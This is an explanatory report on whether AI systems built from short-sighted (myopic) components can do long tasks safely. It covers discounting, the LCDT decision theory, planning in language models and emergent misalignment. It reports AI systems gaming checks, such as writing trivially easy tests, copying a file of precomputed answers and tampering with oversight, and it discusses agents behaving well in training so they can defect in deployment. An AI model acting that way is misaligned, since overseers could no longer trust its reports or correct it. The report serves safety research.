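# Myopic AI components and safe long-horizon competence

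## The question and the background it needs

Myopic (short-sighted) AI components are AI models that each do a bounded part of a larger job. Developers train them to do well only at the next step, with no credit for what happens after it. Some AI safety researchers propose building very capable systems from such components. They reason that if long plans are what make a capable AI dangerous, an AI made of parts that don't plan far ahead should be less dangerous. It may also be less useful, since much of the work people want from a capable AI takes many steps and brings its benefits late.

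In this report, a *component* is one trained model or agent that does a bounded part of a job. The *system* is all the components plus whatever assigns, values, records and selects their work. A *horizon* is the number of future steps that count in a decision or training signal.

### Why long horizons worry researchers, and why people want them anyway

An agent pursuing a distant reward has reasons to act now that an agent pursuing a near one lacks. Money, computing power and access to accounts help with nearly any later purpose, so they are worth acquiring early, even at some sacrifice. The agent would lose the reward if it were shut down or corrected midway, so it has reason to put some effort into avoiding that. Behaving well under observation may also give it the freedom to behave otherwise later. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) concluded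 that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive humans and thwart human control. They also thought that testing a sufficiently capable agent would probably not uncover this tendency, and they proposed a ban on building such agents.

The worry also has a more everyday version. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on training that looks only one step ahead, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) observe that longer tasks make an agent harder to oversee. The agent gets the chance to tamper with oversight tools, has more possible courses of action, and reaches situations people know less well.

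Still, people want long-horizon work done. In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects strong incentives to train AI for goals like a company's profit a year from now. Even basic harmlessness involves distant outcomes, since a chatbot should refuse to help with a bomb that won't go off for ten years.

Competence at long tasks is also arriving quickly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates AI agents by the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which they succeed half the time. By November 2026 the best models had reached about a working week and the figure was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. (METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls this number a "time horizon". It measures how difficult a task is, which is a different thing from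 how many future steps counted in the model's training.)

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that training by reward has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. A training signal based on the real outcome is therefore hard to get for jobs where that outcome is far off, which is as much a problem for far-sighted training as for short-sighted training.

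### Rewards, discounting and reward hacking

An *agent* is anything that repeatedly observes a situation (the *state*) and picks an action. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. For an agent built on a language model, the policy is the neural network itself, and an action might be a reply to a user or a command typed into a computer. A *reward* is a number that scores what the agent did. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries things, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely, without anyone having to show the agent a correct answer.

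Reward often comes late, which makes training difficult. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman give the example of a chess program that sacrifices its queen. The move looks bad for several turns and then wins the game, so training has to credit the sacrifice with a victory that comes much later. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes how hard this is when the only feedback is success or failure at the end. It is then unclear which actions deserve credit, and an agent that succeeds after taking needless risks scores as well as a careful one.

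The usual way to make later rewards count is to add them all up, shrinking each one according to its delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1, and each reward is multiplied by it once for each step of delay. Training pushes the policy towards behaviour that gives the highest G on average.

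Suppose a coding agent can patch a bug crudely for an immediate reward of 5, or spend two steps finding the real cause, earning nothing, and collect 10 on the third. The crude patch is worth 5 whatever γ is, while the careful repair is worth 10γ². If γ is 0.9, the repair is worth 8.1, and the agent learns to be careful. If γ is 0.5, the repair is worth 2.5, and the agent learns to patch. The two options are worth the same when γ is about 0.71. When γ is 0, the repair is worth nothing because only the immediate reward, r₀, is left in the sum. Farquhar and colleagues call this last case myopic optimisation.

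Instead of spending two steps finding the cause, an agent could spend them quietly disabling the test that would have caught a bad patch. If the reward afterwards is again 10, the calculation is the same, so any discount factor high enough to make finding the cause worth the wait does the same for tampering. A discount factor of 0 makes myopia attractive because it removes the incentive to tamper, but the difficulty is that it also removes the incentive to find the cause.

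Tampering of this sort is a case of *reward hacking*, which is getting high reward by behaviour the designer did not want. Farquhar and colleagues split it into two kinds. In *single-step* reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. A familiar example is sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they already believe because human raters tend to score agreement highly. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the high reward requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Their example is an agent that writes the tests for a program and then the program itself. It can write tests that are correct but trivially easy, then pass them with poor code. Both steps are necessary because the easy tests earn no reward without code that passes them, and the poor code would have failed proper tests.

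Multi-step hacking is harder to catch than single-step hacking because there are more sequences of actions than single actions, and an early step can undermine the check on a later one. Farquhar and colleagues also recall a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. The rules of Go define winning perfectly, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good strategy. When the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling strategy that scores well could be a discovery or a hack, and the overseers may be unable to tell which.

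Short-horizon training targets only multi-step reward hacking. With γ at 0, an agent gains nothing by writing easy tests so that its later code will pass, but it gains as much from flattery as before. Lengthening the horizon does not eliminate flattery and similar tricks either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that chatbots trained over whole conversations instead of single replies exploited the scoring model through some of the same tricks, such as stacking several questions into one message.

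In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models chains of up to seven tasks, each of which needed the output of the one before. Hacking was rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose slowly through four, jumped at five and then levelled off. This is weaker support for keeping horizons short than it first appears, partly because each model attempted only five chains of each length. The fifth task was also the first that the grader checked against data hidden from the agent. Thaman attributes the jump to this, because an honest agent could check its own work on the first four tasks but not from the fifth on. Some of the hacks also needed hardly any planning. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model noticed a file of precomputed answers in a nearby folder and copied it, which a component with a horizon of a step or two could also do.

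The benchmark links hacking to long jobs with uncheckable steps, which is not quite the same as linking it to long plans. It also shows that simpler remedies are worth trying first. Moving such files out of reach and tightening the checks cut the hacking rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant loss in completed tasks. Thaman expects that remedy to become less effective as models find subtler exploits, which are the kind researchers proposed myopic components to address.

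### Two questions, and why markets bear on them

The proposal works only if two separate conditions hold. First, components that each look one step ahead must do a long task well when combined. Second, if no component has an incentive to set up a later hack, the combined system must not develop that incentive.

Only some long jobs really test long-horizon competence. METR's idea of a long task is something like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Short-sighted choice can do badly on tasks that build on earlier steps. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) finds that language-model agents that pick each step by a local score commit early to choices they cannot undo, and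 that the result can be arbitrarily far from the best one. Comparing more candidate steps by the same score does not help, but looking even one step further ahead does in some cases where every purely local method fails. The paper concludes that long tasks need an explicit evaluation of the future, though it does not follow that each component has to do the evaluating.

According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), current alignment methods mostly judge isolated outputs, so they leave out how months of use affect the user.

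Barak and Edelman are more hopeful. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. People can judge an engineer's work on its merits, but must wait years to see whether a chief executive's strategy succeeds. Barak and Edelman expect the all-AI firm to have no decisive advantage, because the world is chaotic enough that, beyond some point in the future, a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule. As evidence they cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations, on which the heads of large companies averaged 6.7 and doctors 7.4. These scores are some evidence of how societies fill these jobs, but little evidence of what a much better planner could do in them. The essay was also written when reinforcement learning had had little success outside games, which is no longer true.

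They also say that AI systems with only short-term goals cannot, by design, have the goal of taking over the world. Even if that is true of each component, it doesn't settle whether the combined system is safe. Suppose one component writes code and another writes tests, and a reviewer rewards the test-writer immediately. Nobody ever rewards the test-writer for easy tests. But if the developer repeatedly keeps the test-writers whose projects finish with the highest scores, easy tests will tend to become more common with each generation, and the multi-step hack will return without any component having planned it.

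Markets are useful evidence because they are old, well-studied systems in which people with short horizons make decisions with distant consequences. A trader may hold a share for an afternoon, but the prices such traders set help determine whether a company opens a mine that will run for thirty years. Sometimes this serves the distant future well. At other times it leads to neglect of the future or to a bubble, in which the hope of resale holds an asset's price above the present value of everything it will pay its holders. Economists have studied both good and bad outcomes, in real markets and in the laboratory, and can compare the arrangements that led to each. The comparison with AI is loose, because traders are bound by laws and live on after their trades, while AI components may be copies of a single model that make the same mistake at the same time.

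### Where foresight can reside

A system that does long jobs well has foresight somewhere. There are four places to look.

- Inside the components. A model may plan many steps ahead even though its training rewarded only one, and then the parts were never short-sighted in the way that was supposed to make them safe.
- In a signal that scores the present step by its later usefulness. A market price can do this, and so can an overseer's approval or a value function, which is a learned estimate of the reward still to come. The component only has to follow the signal.
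- In a coordinator, human or machine, that makes the long plan and hands out short jobs. The human chief executive in Barak and Edelman's first firm is one.
- In an outer loop, meaning a process that keeps, drops or adjusts components by results over a longer period than their training covered. The developer who picks among test-writers is running one.

Real systems mix these. For any of them, it matters what keeps the foresight accurate and whether any part of the system can benefit from making it inaccurate.

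In an example from Carlsmith, someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how, and asks an AI for the next steps. When the AI makes a suggestion, it cares only about the reward for that suggestion. If the person can recognise a good step but cannot think of one, the AI's best way to earn reward is to suggest steps that actually lead to the money. The AI supplies the ideas and the person decides which to approve, so the person's judgement keeps the foresight accurate. The AI could exploit that judgement by being persuasive. Carlsmith thinks this failure would be fairly mild, since it would produce plans that look good but do not work, rather than plans for a takeover.

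Carlsmith still takes several objections seriously. On competence, some tasks may be too hard for people even to check, and training far-sighted systems directly may get better results. On safety, developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to keep them short-term, and a powerful short-term agent may be easy to convert into a long-term one. The example also assumes the AI is not powerful enough to seize control of the reward.

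## What "myopic" means, and the cases that separate its meanings

Carlsmith's adviser, which cares only about the reward for its current suggestion, is myopic in the simplest sense. Researchers also use the word for several other properties, and an AI can have one of them without the rest. The safety argument depends on the AI never giving up anything now for a later benefit, but an AI can meet some of the definitions and still make that trade.

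### Discount factors, episodes and reasoning

The strictest reward-based definition of myopia is a discount factor of 0. *Open Problems in Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) calls this time-limited myopia. Its standard example is an AI rewarded for how well it imitates a person. The AI would never imitate badly now to make its job easier later, for example by giving the person a simple plan so that it could then copy them carrying it out.

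A looser definition lets the agent look ahead, but only to the end of the current *episode*. An episode is one run of a task, lasting anywhere from one step to thousands, after which training resets everything and starts again. If a coding agent writes its easy tests and its poor code within one episode, that hack earns just as much reward under an episode limit. The limit only removes the incentive to make the next project's tests easy.

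Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) describes a "myopic fitness seeker" as a model that cares only about performing well in ways that people can verify shortly after it answers. If asked about events five years away, such a model would aim for a forecast that looks good today.

These definitions all concern what an agent wants. Developers cannot set that directly, but they do control the training. *Myopic training* reinforces an action only by reward given at that step or shortly after. *Myopic cognition* is reasoning that does not give up a present gain for a later one. Xu and Hubinger think myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it, and they say nobody has yet worked out precisely what myopic cognition is. For instance, a language model could pick up long-term aims from the human writing it first learned from, and keep them through myopic training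 as long as they never reduced its reward.

An agent with myopic cognition can still think about the future. Farquhar and colleagues combine short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted reward, so that an overseer scores each step by how useful it is likely to be later. To score well, the agent may have to predict what will happen in a year. It is still myopic if it makes that prediction only to improve today's score and would not give up any of that score to influence what happens in a year.

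Ignorance of the future can look like myopia. Suppose an agent values next year's reward as highly as today's but forecasts badly, with an error whose variance grows in proportion to the delay t. Its best estimate of a distant reward is a mixture of its forecast and the average reward in such situations. The forecast's share of the mixture is

1/(1 + αt)

where α is the error variance added per step, divided by the variance of the rewards themselves. With α at 0.1, a forecast ten steps ahead gets half the weight of a certain one, and the agent acts much as if it discounted the future. Cut the error variance to a tenth and the weight rises to 0.91. An AI that is safe only because it predicts badly therefore becomes less safe as it improves, while a discount factor of 0 stays at 0.

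The length of a task does not determine how far ahead an agent looks. A model that answers a single email can word the reply to influence what happens next year, and an agent with a discount factor of 0 can run a help desk for months, always choosing the action that gives the most immediate reward.

### The button game

Xu and Hubinger test these definitions with a small game. Pressing a button gives the agent a reward of 1 in this episode and subtracts 10 from its reward in the next. An agent that multiplies the next episode's reward by γ values a press at 1 − 10γ, so it presses if γ is below 0.1 and refrains if γ is above 0.1.

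The designers want the agent to press. An agent that refrains gives up a small gain now for something better later, which is the same kind of trade an AI makes when it behaves well in training so that it can misbehave once people rely on it. An agent that presses reveals its goal while its developers can still correct it.

If every agent in a long line presses, each gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a net of −9. The exception is the first agent, which has no predecessor and gets 1. If every agent refrains, each gets 0. All but the first are 9 better off if everyone refrains, but an agent with a discount factor of 0 gains nothing from its own restraint and should press. Xu and Hubinger found several reasons why it might refrain anyway.

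One is that the agents are copies of each other and know it. An agent might reason that its predecessor, running the same program, probably made the choice it is about to make. Suppose it thinks its predecessor pressed with probability p if it presses, and with probability q if it refrains. It then expects 1 − 10p from pressing and −10q from refraining, so it does better to refrain whenever p exceeds q by more than 0.1. For near-identical copies, p − q would be close to 1. This reasoning is called *superrationality*, and it involves no concern for the future.

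Whether an agent reasons like this depends on its *decision theory*, its rule for turning beliefs and wants into a choice. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an action brings about. The predecessor has already chosen, so pressing earns 1 more whatever the predecessor did, and an agent using this theory presses. *Evidential decision theory* also counts what an action indicates about things it does not cause, so an agent using it does not press. The possibility of copies therefore means that neither a zero discount factor nor an episode limit guarantees myopic behavior, but it is not a counterexample to a definition that also requires causal reasoning.

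A dilemma against one's own replica is a thought experiment for humans, but Oesterheld (2019) points out that it is easy to set up for agents whose code can be copied, and that successful software normally exists in many copies.

Training can push a model towards causal decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, on games against copies of itself. If both copies cooperated, each got 1; if both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. Each attempt's grade was its average score against the other 15 in its group. Defectors outscore cooperators in any mixed group, so training reinforced defection, although a group of cooperators would have earned more. Afterwards the model was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. Of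 its answers to 130 questions, 24 moved from the evidential to the causal side and 2 moved the other way.

The researchers chose this set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they think the pressure may be much weaker in ordinary training with several agents. Models without such training seem to lean away from causal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory, which favours cooperating with copies, in all 100 answers. A model may not act on the theory it endorses in discussion, but a developer shouldn't assume that it will reason causally.

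### Not knowing when or whether one exists

In another version of the game, a press takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent does not know which step it is at. If it puts the chance of being past step 1,000 at r, it expects 1 − 10r from pressing, so it refrains when r is above 10 per cent. This agent cares only about its present reward and may reason purely causally, so the requirement that dealt with copies does not help here. To handle this case, the definition must also require the agent to be certain of its own place in time, which is a peculiar condition.

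Xu and Hubinger show the same effect with two selfish players in a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game Kimi played. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a referee swaps their moves before scoring the game. A lone defector can then expect only 0.5, less than the 1 from joint cooperation, so selfish players cooperate. With these payoffs, any chance of a swap above one in three is enough. Similarly, an AI unsure whether it is in training or in real use may behave well in case this is an occasion when good behaviour is rewarded.

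In *counterfactual mugging*, the agent has two buttons. STOP ends the game and gives it a reward of 1. DEFERENCE reduces its reward by 1 and gives 10 to the agent of the previous episode. The agent already exists, so STOP looks better by 2. But its predecessor may have decided whether to let it exist by predicting which button it would press. An agent that chooses the policy it would have wanted before knowing that it existed will press DEFERENCE. The discount factor doesn't affect this choice, because it applies to later rewards and the beneficiary came earlier. An agent that takes its existence as given and reasons causally will press STOP, unless it suspects that it *is* the prediction, a simulation running inside its predecessor. In that case, it again doesn't know where it is. Xu and Hubinger worry that a deployed AI might go on serving the aims of its earlier versions, particularly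 if doing so requires little sacrifice.

The last difficulty with these definitions is that any behaviour fits some myopic goal. An agent whose immediate goal is not to press the button would refrain from pressing it and still be perfectly myopic. More generally, given a record of everything an agent did, we can define a goal that awards 1 point at each step for the recorded action and 0 for any other. Even a ten-year plot then counts as the pursuit of immediate points. This doesn't refute any of the definitions, but it means that none of them guarantees safety and that no record of behaviour can prove an agent myopic.

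Xu and Hubinger doubt that the extreme cases matter in practice, because the goals they involve are more complicated than the ones training usually produces. Milder cases are more plausible. For example, an AI that wants a person's approval right now has an immediate reason to tamper with that person, while one that only wants to imitate the person has less reason to.

### Which routes an agent uses

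How far ahead the agent looks explains little of this. Demski (2019) suggests in *Partial Agency* looking instead at the routes by which an agent's choices affect what it wants. A *partial agent* uses only some of these routes. Forming beliefs is an example. When a forecast and the world disagree, a good forecaster changes the forecast, although changing the world would make them match just as well. On this view, causal decision theory is more partial than evidential decision theory because it ignores what an agent's choice indicates about its copies' choices.

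Demski also explains how training could produce partial agents without an explicit rule against manipulation. Suppose a neural network could make the next question easier by answering the current one slightly wrong. Training would penalize the parts of the network responsible for the wrong answer, but it would reward whichever parts answered the easier question well, including those that did nothing to make it easier. The parts responsible for the manipulation would therefore lose influence to the others until the manipulation stopped. Demski describes the argument as rough intuition, and it would fail if the same parts both gave the wrong answer and answered the easier question.

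The argument covers influence from one question to the next, but Wei Dai noted in a reply to Demski that a capable enough predictor could cheat within a single question, by taking over the computer and overwriting the stored answer used to score it. A forecast that causes the bank run it predicts also scores well on its own question. A discount factor of 0 doesn't prevent either case. Demski agreed that requiring a predictor to use only the intended route is a stronger condition than myopia.

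### LCDT, a repair and its costs

Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, propose closing off one kind of route entirely. Ordinary causal decision theory fails two of their test games, both about deception. In one, an agent earns reward by matching a person's choices over many rounds. If it gets every early round wrong, the person will copy it in the last round, which has a large prize. A causal reasoner that counts the reward from every round will deliberately fail all the rounds before the last.

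In a second game, the agent cannot tell training from deployment. Defecting in training earns a reward of 1 and ends the game, defecting in deployment earns 4, and cooperating throughout earns nothing. With one training step and one deployment step, an agent that defects with probability d has an expected reward of d + 4d(1 − d), which is highest when d is 5/8. (Shimi and Hubinger quote one third, which is the answer to an older puzzle with different payoffs.) So the agent cooperates with probability 3/8 to get a chance at the larger reward in deployment, though its developers would much rather it always defected and got caught.

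LCDT stands for "lonely causal decision theory". The agent draws a causal diagram of its situation and marks which parts are decisions. Before choosing, it cuts the last link in every path from its own choice to any other decision, including its own later ones, and replaces that link with a fixed guess about what it will do. It therefore treats all those other decisions as beyond its influence. In the matching game, it sees no way to affect what the person will do in the last round, so it answers correctly from the start. In the second game, it sees no way to affect the overseer during training, so only deployment seems to matter and it always defects. It also sees no point in rewriting itself, which Xu and Hubinger had expected an ordinary causal reasoner to do because other decision theories do better.

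LCDT doesn't limit how far ahead an agent can plan. In the original button game, an LCDT agent that cares equally about all episodes won't press the button, because no decision comes between the press and the later penalty. It could also plan decades ahead if the plan worked through machinery rather than anyone's choices. Whether an agent uses LCDT is therefore nearly independent of whether it has a zero discount factor.

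The most obvious drawback is that such an agent can't ask someone to open a door. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge this, and also that the agent would be indifferent among all its options if its reward were a person's approval. That is a problem for Carlsmith's adviser, which is useful only because it wants its suggestions approved. Shimi and Hubinger would instead use LCDT agents as simulators that predict what a wise person, or an imagined hierarchy of people consulting one another, would do next. The simulated people may plan far ahead, but the simulator itself only tries to get the next prediction right and has no reason to make later ones easier.

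Critics raised further problems in the discussion under the proposal. Suppose an LCDT agent can burn a man's kite. LCDT requires it to expect that he will have the same choices afterwards, so it is sure that the kite is gone and fairly sure that he is flying it. Hubinger accepted the contradiction because it arises only at the moment of choice and the agent learns from an uncut model. A critic answered that the agent would then cause any amount of harm to people for a tiny gain elsewhere, or delete itself to free disk space. Hubinger replied that LCDT is only meant to ensure that an agent that would misbehave later also misbehaves in training, where developers can see the fault and fix it. This is a fair defence of LCDT as protection against deception, but it assumes that training includes the situations where the harm would occur.

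Some of the other objections weaken that promise too:

- The agent could predict which button a person will press and rewire the buttons. Shimi replied that it would reveal the wiring to any observer, because it would not expect to influence them. The critic thought it would merely make no effort to hide the wiring, and might make none to reveal it.
- The rule works only if the diagram marks people as decision-makers. If the agent models a person as a mass of cells, nothing gets cut.
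- A hostile party could run a thousand simulations of the agent and have a simple program reward each one for a chosen action. The agent might then act to please the program in case it is one of the thousand. LCDT does not help, because the reward does not pass through anyone's decision.
- Even the simulator may not work. An accurate simulation of people probably contains parts that count as agents, and LCDT would then misjudge the effect of adjusting them. Hubinger called this a real concern.

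On long tasks, the agent's behavior depends heavily on its fixed guess about its own later choices. If it assumes that it will do nothing after this step, it has no reason to gather information or think a problem through in stages. If it assumes that it will go on choosing much as it does now, it can start building a factory today, expecting to finish it later. Shimi agreed with this description but did not know where the guess should come from.

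## Does short-horizon training produce short-horizon reasoning?

Developers cannot write a decision theory into a neural network. The hope behind myopic training is that a model rewarded only for the present step will not pursue anything later anyway. That inference needs four premises:

- Training on immediate reward cuts off every signal from later steps.
- A model trained this way gains nothing by working out what will happen later.
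- If it works that out anyway, it does so only to score well now.
- What it wants during training is what it will want afterwards.

The premises about signals and ability are mostly false. The argument then rests on what the model wants, where the evidence is much thinner.

### How later steps leak into the training signal

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In its basic training it reads existing text and predicts each next token, and the training procedure scores each prediction separately. This looks like a horizon of one token, but Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explain why it is longer. The model's calculations at one token stay available to it at later tokens. If ℓⱼ is the error at token j and θᵢ stands for the model's weights as it uses them at token i, training follows the sum of

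∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, over all pairs with j ≥ i

The terms with j = i improve the present prediction. The terms with j > i reward the model for preparing for later ones.

Wu and colleagues deleted the terms with j > i and compared the resulting myopic models with ordinary ones. They wanted to distinguish *pre-caching*, where a model calculates something useless now because it will help later, from *breadcrumbs*, where calculations that help now also happen to help later.

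Pre-caching was clear in an artificial task. At random positions, a small model had to output a sum of sines of the previous ten inputs, which was too much to compute accurately all at once. In one version, only 1% of positions required this sum, so any given sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. The ordinary model still calculated the sines in advance. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

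On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A small GPT-2 model had an error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens scored 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Myopic training did far worse on multiplication, where intermediate work mattered. The ordinary model multiplied a four-digit number by an eight-digit one correctly 99% of the time, compared with 26% for the myopic model. The gap on text also widened with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but those models had ordinary training first, and some of the gap may come from having to undo it.

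Later steps can also affect how an agent's earlier actions are scored in training. An overseer might watch a whole run before scoring each action in it, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls *semi-myopia*. This makes scoring easier because the overseer can see, for example, how an email was received before judging it. But if the agent's first ten actions mislead the overseer about how well things turned out, all ten get high scores. Training then reinforces the whole plan, much as far-sighted training would.

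### Ngo's case against myopic training

Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training has a major drawback and no clear safety benefit. The drawback is that actions must be judged before their results are known. To train AlphaGo, developers needed only a rule for determining who had won. Scoring each move individually would have required someone who already understood Go at AlphaGo's level, and Ngo thinks this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

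Ngo's main argument about safety is that a useful score for the present step must already include an estimate of the future. Take the coding agent that can patch a bug for an immediate 5, or spend two steps finding the cause and collect 10 on the third. With a discount factor of 0.9, an overseer could get a myopic agent to do the careful repair by scoring its three steps 8.1, 9 and 10. Each score is the discounted value of what is still to come. Any such scoring rule M(s, a), for action a in state s, corresponds to an ordinary reward under which a far-sighted agent would make the same choices:

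R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. For the repair this gives 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0, then 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, then 10, which are the original rewards. To collect the 8.1, the myopic agent has to recognise which action leads towards a repair, so reasoning about consequences helps under both kinds of training.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the equivalence shows less than it seems to, because even random scores correspond to some reward in this way, and an agent following random scores would not seek power. Whether an agent seeks power depends on the scores people would actually give. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, thinks people are better at approving actions than at designing rewards. A small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophe the highest-scoring option, but a small mistake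 in approval probably can't. In one well-known case, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, behavior that nobody watching would have approved of.

Ngo replied that this works for tasks where people already know what good behaviour looks like. If an agent invents new strategies, the overseer must predict where each one leads and rate the outcome, and a mistake in that prediction affects many scores. Ngo's example is an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, with propaganda for AI spread across the book. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer must predict the rest, and reading that prediction may persuade the overseer to give a higher score. If the overseer can't predict in that much detail, it also can't reward an agent for making the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone needs them.

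Hubinger pointed out that this argument doesn't cover an agent scored only on how closely it matches what the overseer would have written, because that agent gets no reward for persuading anyone. Ngo accepted the point but doubted that imitation would keep up with other methods.

Ngo was also relaxed about the tampering that a discount factor of 0 is meant to discourage. Ngo thought agents were unlikely to stumble on chances to tamper, and that an agent that tampered deliberately would already have the motive. This was easier to believe in 2020 than it is now, because Thaman's agents found answer files by looking around their folders, without needing luck.

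Despite these disagreements, Ngo, Shah and Demski all thought that myopic training was unlikely to produce myopic cognition.

### Planning ahead in models trained on the next token

A 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku provides some evidence about whether training on the next token leaves a model unable to plan. The researchers studied how the model completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers examined the model's *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and wrote different words leading up to it. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems,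 the second line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated.

Haiku had also been through later stages of training, so its results can't show that next-token training alone is enough to produce planning. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Many were *base* models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers took the average difference in internal activity between lines ending in two different rhymes and added it at the end of the first line. In most models, this switched the rhyme at the end of the second line about as reliably as the model normally rhymed. To test whether the second line's earlier words prepared for the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the final word and had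 the model complete the second line. Every model supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance. The effects were stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found less evidence of planning. They say a model plans only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to produce both that word and earlier words that fit it. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Of the five model sizes whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an". When they changed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it fit it no better than the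 original words had. This conflicts with Maar and colleagues' result, perhaps partly because Hanna and Ameisen let the models keep seeing the first line, which could still suggest the old rhyme.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that the coming rhyme could be decoded from the internal activity at the line break in the largest models of three families. When they replaced that activity with activity from another couplet, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the other couplet's rhyme, doing so up to 63% of the time. The other models kept relying on the first line's rhyme word as they wrote the second line. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but it shows that a model can carry information about future text without using it.

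So next-token training does not rule out planning, although the plans in these experiments cover only about one line of verse, and the models are much smaller than the leading ones. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why reinforcement learning might encourage more planning. During next-token training, the text continues correctly whatever the model predicted, so the model is penalized little for preparing poorly. During reinforcement learning, it has to continue from what it wrote.

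A model can plan a rhyme solely to improve its current prediction. A poet who writes "like a starving" has an ending in mind, and guessing that ending makes the next word easier to predict. So none of this shows that the models have goals for what happens later.

### Ability without the motive

Hubinger thinks myopic cognition is worth aiming for, but he accepts that a competitive myopic agent would need to fully understand how to do long-term reasoning. It would lack only the motive, like the LCDT simulator, which imitates people with long-term plans but has no such plans itself.

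A critic answered that an agent able to work out distant consequences is already close to pursuing some of them, and that wanting *only* to imitate would be very unnatural for such a mind. Hubinger agreed that such an agent would pursue distant consequences by default, though not inevitably, and said the hardest part is finding a training process that avoids this.

Ngo asked what in myopic training would favour an agent that thinks "what would the overseer do here?" over one that thinks "how do I bring about what the overseer wants?" Training can distinguish between the two only when a later gain requires giving up some present reward. In those cases, myopic training penalises the agent with the long-term aim, whereas far-sighted training may favour it. The size of this advantage depends on how often such conflicts come up in training, and a model that learned to recognise them could give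 the rewarded answer and keep its long-term aim.

The feedback that makes a short-horizon agent useful may also encourage long-horizon reasoning. Carlsmith thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, even when the episodes are short.

### When narrow training changes more than its target

A model's behaviour can also change in areas that its training did not cover. In *emergent misalignment*, developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on a small set of examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour, and it starts behaving badly in other areas too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

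The case most relevant to myopic training is a study by Taylor and colleagues (2025), described in the forum post *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*. They fine-tuned models to cheat on harmless tasks, such as writing poetry or simple code, by exploiting how the tasks were scored. The models then fantasised about setting up dictatorships and encouraged harmful acts. A discount factor of 0 doesn't reduce the reward for single-step cheats, so myopic training could reinforce cheats like these and change the model's behaviour well beyond the task.

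These experiments do not show that myopic training creates long-term schemers. They mostly measure what a model says when asked questions, and none shows a model giving up present reward for something later. The numbers are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate for the same answers shifts substantially with the choice of judge and does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

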